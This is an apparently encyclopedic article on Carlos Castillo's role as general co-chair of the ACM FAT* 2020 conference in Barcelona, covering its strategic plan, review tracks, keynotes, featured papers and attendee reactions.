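# Carlos Castillo as general co-chair of the ACM FAT* 2020 conference in Barcelona

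## The conference before Barcelona and the job of its general chairs (2018 to early 2019)

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency is a yearly academic meeting about computer systems that sort, score and rank people, and the harm such systems can do. ACM stands for the Association for Computing Machinery, the professional society of computer scientists. The conference was called FAT* from 2018 until January 2020 and has been called FAccT since. Its third edition, the first in Europe, took place in Barcelona from 27 to 30 January 2020. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, and Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar, ran it as general co-chairs.

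The organizers describe their subject as fairness, accountability and transparency in "socio-technical systems", meaning a technology considered together with the people and institutions that use it or feel its effects. A paper from the first conference, *Gender Shades*, illustrates this. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph of the face. They first examined two collections of photographs that researchers used as benchmarks for facial analysis, and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. A program can score well on such a collection and still fail badly on people with darker skin, so they built a new collection, balanced by gender and skin type, and ran the three programs on it. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

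### New York and Atlanta

FAT* grew out of workshops. The main one, on fairness in machine learning (programs that learn their rules from data), had run for more than four years when the first full conference opened at New York University's law school on 23 February 2018. A committee of 46 researchers had picked 17 papers and six tutorials for the two days, according to the press release from ACM FAccT. The proceedings, *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency*, edited by Friedler and Wilson (2018), cover topics from feedback loops in predictive policing to discrimination in targeted advertising. One of the two best-paper awards went to a study of a risk-prediction tool at a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The conference sold out at 450 people and accepted a quarter of the papers submitted, according to ACM FAT*'s call for papers for the next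 edition.

That edition, the first under ACM's name, took place in Atlanta from 29 to 31 January 2019. More than 500 people attended, including lawyers, policymakers and people from industry as well as academics. Jamie Morgenstern, one of the organizers, said in Georgia Tech's *Fairness in Machine Learning Conference Comes to Atlanta* (2019) that if computer scientists held the conversation among themselves, "we will invariably get it wrong".

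The committee list only partly supports Morgenstern's account. ACM FAccT lists eight tracks for 2019, each a division of the call for papers with its own chairs. Seven had titles such as "Systems", "Statistics/Machine Learning" or "Empirical Studies". Law, policy and critical analysis shared the eighth, which had two of the 23 track chairs. The Barcelona organizers would divide the tracks differently. According to the same list, Morgenstern and danah boyd, a researcher at Microsoft and founder of the institute Data & Society, were the general chairs, although Georgia Tech's article calls them the "program chairs". That was a different job, held by Alexandra Chouldechova and Fernando Diaz.

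### The Strategic Plan of January 2019

Two committees look after the conference between editions. The Executive Committee, which had seven members in 2019, makes most of the decisions. The larger Steering Committee mainly advises but also votes on certain matters. On 15 January 2019 the Executive Committee agreed on a Strategic Plan with eight goals, and the Steering Committee ratified it on 31 January, the last day of the Atlanta conference. Barcelona was the next conference, and its organizers were the first who could use the ratified plan.

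The committees wanted the conference to be a top-tier place to publish and to grow without losing quality, as any ambitious conference would. They also wanted it to be independent of outside interests, to lead on diversity and inclusion, and to have a "culture of modesty" out of respect for the gravity of the problems under study. The two goals that matter most for the Barcelona programme concern disciplines and topics.

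ACM FAccT (2019) wanted the conference to be a "home" for computer scientists and for people from the many other fields the research needs, though the goal's heading still described it as "focused on computing systems". The conference was still far from that aim. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, classified the 224 papers and abstracts from 2018 to 2021. They labelled 61.3% of them as science and engineering, 29.7% as humanities, social sciences and arts, and 9.9% as law (a paper could carry several labels). Fairness was a topic in 69%, accountability and transparency in 26% each, and machine learning dominated throughout. The figures include two conferences held after the plan, and Laufer and colleagues also found that legal, social-science and ethics work increased over the period, so the balance in 2019 was probably more lopsided towards science and engineering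 than the four-year totals.

The committees tried to keep the conference's topics both broad and focused, with a "big tent" around a "topical core". They defined the core as work to explain and reduce the sociotechnical problems that arise when computer systems make decisions or help to make them. For the big tent, they read each term in that definition as broadly as possible. A paper could deal with direct "allocative" harms, where a system withholds something such as a loan or a job, or with indirect "representational" ones, where it depicts a group in a demeaning way. It could use theory, interviews, statistics or working software.

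Work that did not engage deeply with the social side of a problem was out of scope. Read strictly, this would exclude a good deal of pure mathematics about fairness. Work on "purely hypothetical sociotechnical problems" was also out of scope; the problems had to be realistic over the near term.

The second exclusion is relevant to the neighbouring field now called AI safety, which studies, among other things, whether future AI systems might escape human control or cause a catastrophe. In 2019 the committees' wording would have excluded a paper solely about a machine that nobody could yet build, but not a paper about the failures of an existing system, whatever its authors thought about AI in the long run.

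It is unclear how strictly the exclusion applied in practice. ACM FAccT describes the plan as aspirational, meant to help the two committees think, and expressly not a governance document. The committees could also redraw the bounds, though "only very explicitly and with great care", and promised to revisit the goals at least every five years. Because the test was what was realistic in the near term, what it excluded would change with the technology even if the wording stayed the same.

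The published papers do show the gap one would expect from the exclusion. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from FAccT and a sister conference, AIES (on AI, ethics and society), with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Words for catastrophic risk and attempts to imagine the world after artificial general intelligence appeared only in the safety papers. Three quarters of the FAccT and AIES papers never mentioned AI safety.

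The two groups of researchers had probably already sorted themselves into different venues, and the committees wrote down a boundary that most authors were already keeping. The comparison does not support blaming the Strategic Plan for the missing vocabulary, because the plan did not apply to AIES, which supplied 833 of the 1,775 papers, and the vocabulary is missing there too. The ethics conferences did not avoid the subject entirely. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a small set of ethics papers (1.48%) that discussed the safety field in order to reject its framing, for instance by arguing that fears about loss of control presume abilities that deployed systems often lack. They also found that jailbreaking, or talking a language model out of its safety restrictions, was among the more recent topics at the ethics conferences.

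### The two chairs

Castillo, who uses they/them pronouns, studied the web before working on fairness. They finished a doctorate at the University of Chile in 2004 on web crawling, the automatic fetching of pages for a search engine. From 2006 to 2012 they worked at Yahoo's research laboratory in Spain on search logs, spam and ways to find good material in what people post online. They then spent three years at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, where they set up a team on crisis computing. The team built tools that sift social media messages during floods, earthquakes and other emergencies, and Castillo later wrote a book on the subject, *Big Crisis Data* (2016).

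The first work on fairness in Castillo's online curriculum vitae is a 2016 tutorial on algorithmic bias, and by 2019 fairness was a large part of their work. Some of this research was on rankings, such as a list of job candidates in which few employers read past the first page. A 2017 paper that Castillo co-wrote introduced FA*IR, an algorithm that builds such a list so that the share of a protected group does not fall significantly below a set minimum at any point from the top down. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, an online list of this research by theme, Castillo credits their doctoral student Meike Zehlike with leading the work on ranking. Castillo also studied recidivism, the chance that an offender will offend again. In 2019 Castillo and three colleagues published a study of risk assessment in Catalonia's juvenile justice system, which examined why machine learning may lead to unfair predictions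 there. It won a best-paper award at a conference on AI and law. From 2019 Castillo also coordinated a university course on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in data processing, with teachers from law and philosophy.

Castillo also sat on the program committee, the pool of reviewers, for FAT* in Atlanta. Three of their coauthors on the biases of social media data held larger posts there. Diaz was program co-chair, and Alexandra Olteanu and Emre Kıcıman chaired the tutorials. Castillo had run other meetings, including several workshops and, as program co-chair, a 2014 conference on web search and data mining. It is unclear whether they had been a general chair before. Their curriculum vitae lists them as program co-chair of ACM's Digital Health conference in 2016 and 2017, but the biography that Castillo provides for others to copy lists them as its general co-chair from 2016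 to 2018.

Hildebrandt was a lawyer and the principal investigator of COHUBICOL, a research project whose name is short for "Counting as a Human Being in the Era of Computational Law". The project studies what happens to the protection that law gives people when software starts to apply the law or predict its outcomes. COHUBICOL (2020) announced Hildebrandt's role as co-chair when the Barcelona conference opened. Hildebrandt does not appear among the organizers or reviewers for Atlanta. The conference had just resolved to be a home for other disciplines, so a lawyer was an obvious fit to co-chair it with a computer scientist, though no one seems to have recorded that reason.

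No public record seems to survive of how or when the two general chairs were chosen. Under ACM FAccT's *FAccT Conference By-Laws* (2020), candidates nominate themselves and propose a location, and the Steering Committee votes about two years ahead. The by-laws also encourage candidates to work in pairs and to host the conference where they are based, and Castillo worked in Barcelona. The timetable, at least, cannot have applied to the Barcelona conference, because two years earlier, in January 2018, the first FAT* had not yet met.

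### What general chairs do, and what they leave to others

The Steering Committee ratified the by-laws on 8 January 2020, nineteen days before the Barcelona conference opened, and the current text includes amendments up to October 2023. The by-laws therefore describe the general chair's job as the committees later wrote it down and are not a record of what Castillo did in 2019. They are still probably a fair guide, because the revision history lists no change to the articles on general and program chairs apart from the conference's new name. Two passages also describe the situation "as of January 2019", which suggests an early draft, and the Atlanta committee had already split the two jobs.

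Under the by-laws, the general chairs are "the primary executives for each year's conference". Most of their work is the logistics of hosting several hundred people. They file the forms for ACM to formally take on the event, draft the budget, get ACM's approval for it and control costs. They also secure the venue, catering, audiovisual equipment and blocks of hotel rooms, set up registration with ACM, maintain the web pages and recruit staff and volunteers. They may build a team to help, with roles such as local chair or budget chair.

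Some of the logistics serve the Strategic Plan's aims. The general chairs work with the diversity and inclusion chairs on needs such as kosher and halal food and gender-neutral bathrooms, and with the sponsorship chairs on keeping registration fees low. Sponsors may give only unrestricted money and get no say in the programme. The conference does not lend its name or support to recruiting events or after-hours parties that outsiders hold alongside it, partly because these don't suit the seriousness of the subject.

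The by-laws specify the general chairs' role in the scholarly programme. Together with the Executive Committee and the diversity and inclusion chairs, they select the program chairs about a year ahead. They help draw up the list of keynote speakers, on which all these people are supposed to reach consensus. They also help decide how many days the conference lasts, how many keynotes it has, and whether paper sessions run one at a time or in parallel.

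The general chairs have no further say over the programme. The program chairs write the call for papers, organize the reviewers and appoint the track chairs, and they and the chairs they appoint have "full autonomy" over what goes into the programme, apart from the keynotes. Their main constraint is the reviewing policy, which requires double-blind review of papers (authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names) and a way to catch conflicts of interest. Castillo's title of general co-chair is therefore good evidence that he and Hildebrandt were responsible for the money, the venue and the team, but no evidence that they accepted or rejected any paper. The by-laws also bar any paper with a general chair among its authors from the conference's awards.

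## Five tracks and a review from a second discipline (June to November 2019)

The Barcelona organizers started looking for authors outside computer science before they had published a call for papers. On 19 June 2019 Maya Ganesh, a member of the committee for social sciences and humanities, wrote to a mailing list for internet researchers. Ganesh (2019), in _Look out for the FAT*2020 CfP_, described FAT* as "primarily a Computer Science + Law conference" that was now responding to critical scholarship from other fields. After the call was published, Ganesh wrote again, acknowledging that earlier years' papers might make people in those fields feel the conference was not for them, and urged them to submit anyway. Submissions had to be full papers of about 8,000 words, not abstracts, and were due in late August.

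### What each track invited

ACM FAT* called for papers in five tracks. The Computer Science track had five areas: two on building fairness or transparency into a system from the start, two on measuring them, and one on methods that involve people in a system's operation.

The law track covered two areas, data protection and non-discrimination. Public debate had focused mostly on transparency, and the ACM FAT* chairs for law wanted papers on the other legal tools against biased decisions. Much of their description concerns the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, and its limits on fully automated decisions. They also asked whether existing liability rules were adequate for automated decisions.

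For the Social Sciences and Humanities track, ACM FAT* wanted work that would "both complement and critically interrogate" the field's research so far. The track had two areas, one for sociology and for science and technology studies, and the other for philosophy and digital ethics. The suggested questions included what is lost when researchers turn a value such as fairness into a formula, and what idea of society the conference's own research rests on.

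The Practice and Experience track was for people who had built, audited or campaigned about real systems. Its listed reviewers included people from Google, Privacy International and Hampshire Constabulary, a British police force. ACM FAT* asked lawyers and social scientists who had studied a system in use to consider this track instead of their own. The Education track, the narrowest in scope, was about teaching across disciplines. ACM FAT* welcomed accounts ranging from a single law course for computer scientists to a joint degree.

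The organizers excluded survey and position papers from the research programme. They cannot have applied the rule very strictly, because the first article in the proceedings is a systematic literature review.

### Which tracks were new

Accounts of the conference differ on whether Law was a new track. Ganesh called the Social Sciences and Humanities, Practice and Experience, and Education tracks "all new" and left Law out. hongsupshin (2020), who had attended every edition, wrote in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* that the organizers had created tracks for both social sciences and law.

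In the call for the Atlanta conference, law shared a track with policy and the humanities (ACM FAT*, 2018). The Barcelona organizers gave law and the humanities separate tracks, so Law was about as new as Social Sciences and Humanities. The Education track had no predecessor. Practice and Experience included some of what Atlanta had covered under audits, applications and systems.

The computing side changed at least as much, because the organizers merged most of Atlanta's other seven tracks into one. Authors could choose several tracks for a paper for Atlanta, but had to choose exactly one for Barcelona.

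### A law paper from August to November

Suppose a lawyer has written a paper arguing that data protection law entitles job applicants rejected by a ranking program to reasons and a way to contest the result. By 15 August 2019, the lawyer registers a title and abstract and chooses the Law track and its data protection area. The lawyer also selects branches of law, such as data protection and labour law, and a region, Europe, because the chairs will look for reviewers who know them. The full paper, anonymized and eight to ten pages long, is due on 22 August.

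Reviewers then "bid" for papers by entering their preferences in the conference software, which assigns the papers. Three lawyers read this one and send their reviews by 18 September. Under the ACM FAT* reviewing guide, they score the paper from 1 to 7 and their confidence in their own judgement from 1 to 5. A paper score of 5 means that a top venue in the reviewer's own discipline would accept the paper. For computer scientists this could be a leading conference, but for lawyers and social scientists it is a leading international journal.

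If the three lawyers rate the paper well, it goes to a fourth reader from another discipline. According to the calendar, the program chairs make this decision, but the reviewing guide assigns it to the track chair. The organizers published no cut-off score. The calendar schedules the decision for 25 September, the reader's assignment by 1 October and the completion of the cross-disciplinary review by 15 October.

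The fourth reviewer of a law paper would be a computer scientist, who might point out that the author assumes the program can produce a reason for each rejection. Many ranking models can't produce one that an applicant could use. The author sees all four reviews on 17 October and has a week to answer them. The reviewers discuss the paper, comment on the answer by 31 October and may change their scores. The track chairs make their preliminary recommendations by 7 November.

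The general chairs, program chairs and track chairs were to meet in Barcelona on 14 November, and the program chairs would then notify the authors. _ACM FAT* 2020 Barcelona, Full Call for Papers_ (Veale, 2019) had given 31 October as the notification date. The organizers later moved it to 15 November and then to "Monday, November 19th", which was a Tuesday. For a few excellent papers that still needed substantial changes, the program chairs could appoint a "shepherd" to check that the author made them.

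All this took more than twelve weeks from the submission deadline, including about three for the cross-disciplinary review. For Atlanta, it had taken seven weeks.

### What the fourth reader could do

For a lawyer's paper, three lawyers were to check the legal method. The fourth reader, a computer scientist, was instead to judge how far the paper took account of "the assumptions and/or implications that regard the other discipline", suggest related work and raise concerns from outside the author's field. The program chairs considered this an integral part of the process, and the guide calls the reviews "pivotal".

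The fourth reader joined the discussion but had no vote on whether to accept the paper. A good objection from this reader could still lead the lawyers to lower their scores or the author to revise the argument, and the track chair could take it into account. Papers that the lawyers had already marked down never got a fourth reader, so they could not benefit from one. Interdisciplinary work is perhaps most likely to suffer from this, since specialists may find it thin by their own standards.

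### Castillo and the November meeting

The 14 November meeting is the only step in the calendar that mentions the general chairs, so it is the only one that connects Castillo to the selection process. The calendar gives only a planned date, and no minutes seem to be public. Nothing shows what either general chair said there or whether they discussed individual papers.

According to ACM FAccT's current FAQ, program chairs consult the general chairs on goals and procedure but not on individual papers. If this was also the case in 2019, Castillo and Hildebrandt would not have decided on any papers, and would have been at the meeting to discuss the programme as a whole or simply as hosts.

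The programme booklet from ACM FAT* (2020) is better evidence of their part in the design. Both signed its welcome, which says "we have appointed dedicated selection committees" for computer science, social sciences and humanities, and law. The "we" may include the program chairs, who appoint the track chairs under the by-laws, but Castillo and his co-chair publicly took responsibility for the arrangement by signing.

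### Publishing in full or as an abstract

Authors also had to choose between archival and non-archival submission. The proceedings included the full text of each archival paper the chairs accepted, but only the abstract of each non-archival one. Authors still had to present non-archival papers in Barcelona.

The choice matters because disciplines publish differently. As Ekstrand noted in *CFP* when announcing the Atlanta call, computer scientists often treat conference proceedings as the final place of publication. A lawyer or sociologist usually needs a journal article, and a journal may refuse a paper that has already appeared in full. With the non-archival option, the paper on job applicants could be presented in January and still go to a law journal. Papers already under review at a journal could also be submitted to the conference.

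*Call for Papers* (boyd, 2018) told potential Atlanta authors that they could treat the conference as a workshop and publish elsewhere. The organizers applied the same page limits and quality standards whether or not an author chose this option, and did not tell reviewers which choice the author had made. The Barcelona conference kept this arrangement.

Few authors used the non-archival option. _FAT* 2020_ (2020), in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists 69 research papers. Eight of them take up a single page and are presumably the non-archival ones. Judging by the titles, at least three of the eight are technical, including one on estimating the uncertainty of a model's predictions, so the option was evidently useful to some computer scientists and statisticians too.

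### How many papers got in

Shortly after the deadline, ACM FAT* announced that "almost 300" full papers were under review. It accepted 69, which, based on that rounded figure, is a little under a quarter and close to the 25% acceptance rate of the two earlier conferences. The organizers do not seem to have published an official rate for 2020 or any figures by track.

Without figures by track, it is unclear whether law and social science papers did as well as computing papers. The programme doesn't settle this, because the organizers arranged the talks by theme. For example, one session on fairness included a linguistic reading of the word "fairness" in the GDPR and a technical paper on making fair decisions with privacy-protected data.

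### Did the tracks help the other disciplines?

The best reason for separate tracks is that people who know a field should judge its work. A legal argument can't be checked against an experiment or a benchmark, and a computer scientist may not notice that it misreads a statute. For the Barcelona conference, three lawyers would review a legal paper and compare it with what good law journals publish.

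Some of the conference's members wanted this kind of separation. When Laufer and colleagues surveyed members, the average rating was 3.95 out of 5 for how far the conference had exposed people to ideas from other disciplines, but only 3.11 for how the reviewers' varied backgrounds had affected the quality of reviewing. Several respondents proposed separating tracks and reviewers by expertise. Another respondent objected that this would create "silos where papers are reviewed only by members of their own disciplines". Only 60 of the 918 people contacted took part, and the questions did not single out Barcelona, so the survey can't show whether reviewing there was any better.

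The Barcelona tracks overlapped, although the worry about silos is reasonable. Of the 41 people listed as Law reviewers, nine were also listed for Social Sciences and Humanities. The tracks also determined only who judged a paper, and its author then spoke in a session with people from other fields. The system probably worked least well for papers that belonged equally to two disciplines. A lawyer and a computer scientist who wrote together had to pick one track, and their paper got at most one reader from the other discipline, who had no vote.

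The conference is harder to defend against the charge that it ranked the disciplines. In their welcome, Hildebrandt and Castillo promised a programme "centered on computer science with strong and diverse cross-disciplinary components". The organizers had called the Atlanta conference "international and interdisciplinary", but the Barcelona call described "an international computer science conference with a cross-disciplinary focus", even though the other disciplines got more room that year.

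The review procedure also leaned toward computer science. If a law or social science paper got a fourth reader, that reader was to be a computer scientist. Law papers had to be accessible to computer scientists, even if this meant compromises on "doctrinal technicalities", but the reviewing guide has no matching requirement for computing papers. The organizers had taken much of the guide from NIPS, a large machine learning conference. They described bidding for papers as usual at computer science conferences, but it would have been unfamiliar to many lawyers.

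Still, it ranked audiences more than scholarship. Lawyers had to write for computer scientists, which was reasonable since computer scientists were probably the majority at the conference, but other lawyers judged the quality of the legal scholarship. For an author in law or the humanities, this review by peers likely mattered more than how the welcome was worded.

Making authors choose a single track also helped with finding suitable reviewers, which became clearer when a later conference dropped the requirement. For the 2025 edition, the program chairs let authors combine any of six "focus areas", and more than half of the papers included the one on evaluation. According to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2025 Review Process* (2025), this made the label "somewhat uninformative" for choosing reviewers, and the chairs advised their successors to look for another approach.

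## Four days in Barcelona (27 to 30 January 2020)

The conference took place at the Barceló Sants, a hotel beside the city's main railway station. Hildebrandt and Castillo's clearest joint statement of its purpose is the welcome they signed at the front of the ACM FAT* booklet. They wanted to "sustain and further improve" the quality of the computer science and to keep building a community across disciplines. ACM FAT* worded the second aim more strongly on its website, as "extending the focus to law and social sciences and humanities research". Hildebrandt and Castillo also wrote that they had done their best to emphasize European issues and research.

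The research papers reflect the European aim only slightly. Five of the titles in the booklet mention European law or a European country, and three of those are about the GDPR. The general chairs had little control over this because authors decide what to submit. Europe is more visible in the parts of the programme that the organizers filled by invitation.

Monday began with a doctoral consortium for PhD students, followed by tutorials in the afternoon. From Tuesday to Thursday, authors presented 69 papers, a figure confirmed by counting the titles in the booklet. The 15 paper sessions all took place in the plenary room with nothing else scheduled at the same time, so lawyers and specialists in ad auctions heard the same talks. Each of these days had a keynote before lunch. On Wednesday and Thursday, the papers ended at 2:50 pm to make room for CRAFT (Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability,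 Fairness and Transparency), a new programme of workshops and panels where participants questioned the field itself. The conference closed with a town hall meeting on Thursday evening.

### Tutorials

The ACM FAT* organizers had asked for three kinds of tutorial. In hands-on tutorials, participants tried out open-source software on their own laptops. Translation tutorials explained one discipline's ideas so that people in another could use them, for instance a legal concept for programmers. Implications tutorials covered the known effects of unfair or opaque systems on people, and the organizers particularly hoped that civil rights lawyers and others close to the people affected would propose them.

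Half of the 14 tutorials listed by ACM FAT* were translation tutorials. Only two were implications tutorials, both about practice inside companies. In one, people from LinkedIn, Amazon and the start-up Fiddler Labs described the difficulties of explaining a model's predictions in commercial use. The other was about how companies organize their work on fairness. The lawyers and advocates the organizers had hoped for appeared mostly in other parts of the programme.

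The organizers also invited two tutorials, both on European data protection law. One was about how "fairness" in the GDPR covers much more than equal treatment of protected groups, and how it applies to manipulative practices. The other was about whether people have a right to know, and perhaps correct, the gender a system has assigned to them.

For *Two computer scientists and a cultural scientist get hit*, one of the translation tutorials, Ganesh, Dechesne and Waseem asked participants to read a paper from an unfamiliar discipline beforehand and note what they found hard. People from different fields were then to act as "interpreters" and "translators" for each other in small groups. One participant, hongsupshin, came away thinking that the computer scientists who wrote one of the papers, on racial bias in online comments, did not know enough about how the people they studied use language.

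### Three keynotes

Two of the three keynote speakers were lawyers, which is a lot for a conference "centered on computer science". Under the by-laws, the general chairs help draw up the list of speakers, so the choice of keynote speakers probably reflects their aims better than the mix of papers does.

Ayanna Howard, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, spoke on Tuesday about people who trust machines too much. Howard described robot experiments, including one in which people followed a robot's decision when they should have doubted it. This was probably a 2016 study in which Howard and colleagues filled a corridor with artificial smoke and had a robot guide volunteers to an exit. The volunteers followed it, even those who had just watched it lose its way. Howard concluded that designers of AI systems have to understand such biases. The abstract of another talk Howard gave that year, *HRI 2020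 Keynote*, mentions healthcare as an area where human judgement should sometimes take priority. The argument matters for law and policy, where a common safeguard is to have a person check the machine's decision, because a checker who trusts the machine too much adds little protection.

On Wednesday Yochai Benkler of Harvard Law School talked about technology and inequality. According to the abstract in the Berkman Klein Center's _Your Guide to BKC @ ACM FAT* 2020_, people and organizations in market societies struggle over how much production happens inside and outside markets, and how far social obligations bind those markets. They try to shape institutions, ideology and technology to their advantage, trading productivity against power. Some societies end up close to oligarchy and others fairly equal. Benkler's working paper *Power and Productivity* (2019) had made the same argument a month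 earlier. If the argument is right, a fairer hiring program leaves open the larger question of who gained the power to decide what such programs do.

Nani Jansen Reventlow, who directed the Digital Freedom Fund, gave the last keynote, on Thursday. The fund supports lawsuits over digital rights in Europe, and Jansen Reventlow argued that laws achieve little until someone enforces them. In *Making Accountability Real*, Jansen Reventlow (2020) recommended "strategic litigation", meaning a case that is part of a wider campaign and seeks a change for more people than the claimants. For example, teachers in Houston sued over a statistical model that was the basis for 221 dismissals in one year. The school district settled and reportedly agreed to stop using the model for such decisions.

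Much of the talk was about choosing cases. American opponents of the death penalty first challenged the execution of juveniles and people with disabilities, where they had a good chance of winning, and only later attacked the penalty itself. Jansen Reventlow also distinguished lawsuits about how to regulate automated decisions from those about "red lines", or whether to use AI for a purpose at all, and regretted that litigators seldom discussed red lines. Litigators could use existing laws for both kinds of lawsuit. A job applicant rejected by a program might invoke the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions, its requirement that data be accurate, or its rule against processing more data than the purpose requires.

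Jansen Reventlow conceded that there were not yet good examples of litigation defining the safeguards for algorithms, but some came soon. Six days after her talk, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that flagged people as likely welfare cheats, because the law behind it violated the right to private life. In August 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled against a Welsh police force's use of facial recognition, in a case she had mentioned as pending. Both courts relied on existing law, as she had said they could.

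### Five of the papers

Campaigners and journalists had claimed that YouTube leads its viewers step by step to more extreme videos. Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, tested the claim on 330,925 videos from 349 channels. They sorted the political channels into three communities. The mildest was the "Intellectual Dark Web", academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ. The "Alt-lite" flirted with white supremacist ideas but denied holding them, and the "Alt-right" openly supported ideas such as a white ethnostate. The researchers compared these communities with a fourth group of ordinary media channels. They used more than 72 million comments as a stand-in for viewing, so that they could follow people over the years.

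About half of the people who commented on Alt-right channels in 2018 also commented on the two milder communities. Many had at first commented only on the milder channels, and this migration was much stronger than migration from the media channels. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a user who followed them. The user could easily get from the Intellectual Dark Web to the Alt-lite, but could reach the Alt-right only through recommended channels, not recommended videos.

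The comments are good evidence that people moved, and the simulation shows that a route existed in the summer of 2019, but neither shows that recommendations caused the movement. The simulated user had no viewing history, whereas YouTube tailors its recommendations to each person, and nobody outside the company could reconstruct what it had recommended in earlier years. Later evidence mostly suggests that the algorithm was not the main cause. Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded volunteers' browsing for a study in *Science Advances*. They found that people mostly reached extremist channels through subscriptions and links from elsewhere, and that recommendations seldom led anyone else there. But YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019, so this result may not hold for earlier years.

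*What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards, 2019) examined three hiring systems used in Britain whose makers said the systems reduced bias. Pymetrics has applicants play games, derives traits such as "delayed gratification" from the results and compares them with those of a company's top performers. HireVue scores video interviews and games. Applied, the only British one, helps employers spot bias but leaves people to evaluate the candidates.

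Both American companies checked their systems against the American "four-fifths" rule, which requires the pass rate of the least successful group to be at least 80% of that of the most successful. If half of the men pass a test and 45% of the women do, the ratio is 0.9 and the test complies. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues argued that employers were importing an American idea of discrimination along with the software. An American product might also make no provision for British applicants' rights under data protection law, including rights to information about how a company used their data.

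The three researchers had to rely on patents, white papers, marketing material and some source code that Pymetrics had released, so they could show how the companies defined bias but not how the systems treated actual applicants. In 2021 researchers at Northeastern University got access to Pymetrics's code and confirmed that it enforced the four-fifths rule, but this did not answer the objection about British law. HireVue announced the same year that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. The legal argument has been somewhat weaker since 2025, when Parliament relaxed Britain's limits on fully automated decisions.

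Ben Green and Salomé Viljoen made a more general argument in *Algorithmic Realism*, using an analogy with legal history. Many American jurists of the late nineteenth century were formalists, who treated law as a closed system from which a judge could deduce the right answer. The legal realists of the following decades replied that judges make choices and that one has to look at how rulings affect people. Green and Viljoen thought that computer scientists still reasoned like the formalists, because they regarded their methods as neutral, ignored whatever did not fit into the model and expected the same method to work everywhere. If a program predicts which defendants will miss their trial, a formalist would try to make the prediction more accurate, while a realist would also ask what judges will do with it and whether giving defendants a bus ticket would help more.

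Later the same day, Abebe and colleagues offered a partial answer to this argument in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, which defended what computer science can contribute. It can measure a social problem, force people to define it precisely, show what is technically impossible, or draw new attention to an old injustice. Yona (2020), in _My highlights from ACM FAT* 2020_, welcomed this defence, having found the usual criticism of computer science too one-sided, but also noted the speaker's caution that each role has its dangers. For instance, researchers might remove the bias they had measured and think their work was done. The two positions are fairly close, since Green and Viljoen wanted computer scientists to work differently and did not ask them to stop.

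*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way for companies to audit their own systems before release. The method borrows from industries with a longer history of audits, such as aerospace, medical devices and finance. Auditors first set the scope and map who is involved, then collect documents, test the system and consider whether the risks are acceptable. Each stage leaves a written record, so someone can later trace a failure to the decision behind it.

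An internal auditor sees data and design choices that a company would not show an outsider. But the company employs the auditor and chooses the principles the system is measured against. Most of the nine authors worked at Google, and the departures of two of them highlighted this weakness. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models (Google said she resigned, and she said she was fired), and Google fired Margaret Mitchell in February 2021. Both cases suggest that the audit framework needs some protection for the people who carry it out, although neither case tested the framework itself.

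### CRAFT

The call for CRAFT, which AlgorithmWatch's *CRAFT* reprinted, invited journalists, activists, artists and public authorities as well as academics to address the field's "blind spots". CRAFT sessions were meant to challenge people, unlike tutorials, which were meant to inform them. Two people reviewed each proposal, one of them from outside its theme. Thirteen of the 52 proposals became sessions. The CRAFT chairs added an open session of five-minute talks and three invited sessions. One of the invited sessions did not take place, and another dealt with the policing of ethnic and religious minorities in Europe.

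On Wednesday evening, *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy* was held in the plenary room. Most work at the conference tried to improve systems, but this session covered when someone should refuse to build them and what happens afterwards. It was a "fishbowl", in which a few people talk in the middle and the audience joins in. According to hongsupshin, the participants discussed giving tech workers more say, making released models harder to copy and regulating some AI systems as if they were weapons. Jansen Reventlow raised much the same question the next day when discussing red lines. Four of the five organizers worked at Microsoft Research, and five of the eleven featured speakers came from Facebook, Google's sister company Jigsaw, Accenture and OpenAI.

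Thursday's panel covered disability, which the usual fairness tests handle badly. These tests compare groups, so the tester must know who belongs to which group. Givens and Morris (2020) pointed out in *Centering Disability Perspectives in Algorithmic Fairness, Accountability, & Transparency* that many disabled people choose not to disclose their disability. Disabilities also vary so much that a system may have few examples of any one of them and treat the people who have it as outliers. Collecting more data might help, but it could also expose people in supposedly anonymous records. The tests that Pymetrics reported in its patent compared applicants by age, gender and ethnicity but not by disability.

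The panel also discussed American employment law, which requires "reasonable accommodations" for disabled applicants. It is unclear what this means when a program assesses them. An employer can give one applicant more time for a written test, but cannot easily adjust a model that learned from other people's results. The panel included an anthropologist and a disability justice advocate as well as computer scientists, and several of the panelists were disabled.

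### What attendees thought

The people who wrote about the conference liked its mix of disciplines. Thakkar (2020), attending a first academic conference, wrote in *Neerja en España #11* that conversations with lawyers and professors outside computer science made it more meaningful than expected. hongsupshin praised the separate tracks and enjoyed CRAFT, having found talks alone too one-sided a way to communicate. These are only a few blog posts, and Thakkar and Yona are both computer scientists. The posts show that the conference broadened some computer scientists' perspectives, but they are little evidence of how the lawyers and activists found it.

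hongsupshin's main complaint was that speakers had only eight minutes, which some of them filled with equations that few people outside their field could follow. Yona's post supports this. Yona is a specialist and was presenting a paper too, but could not fully reconstruct one argument and missed details of another. The timetable explains the limit. It allowed about eleven minutes for each paper, including questions and the change of speaker.

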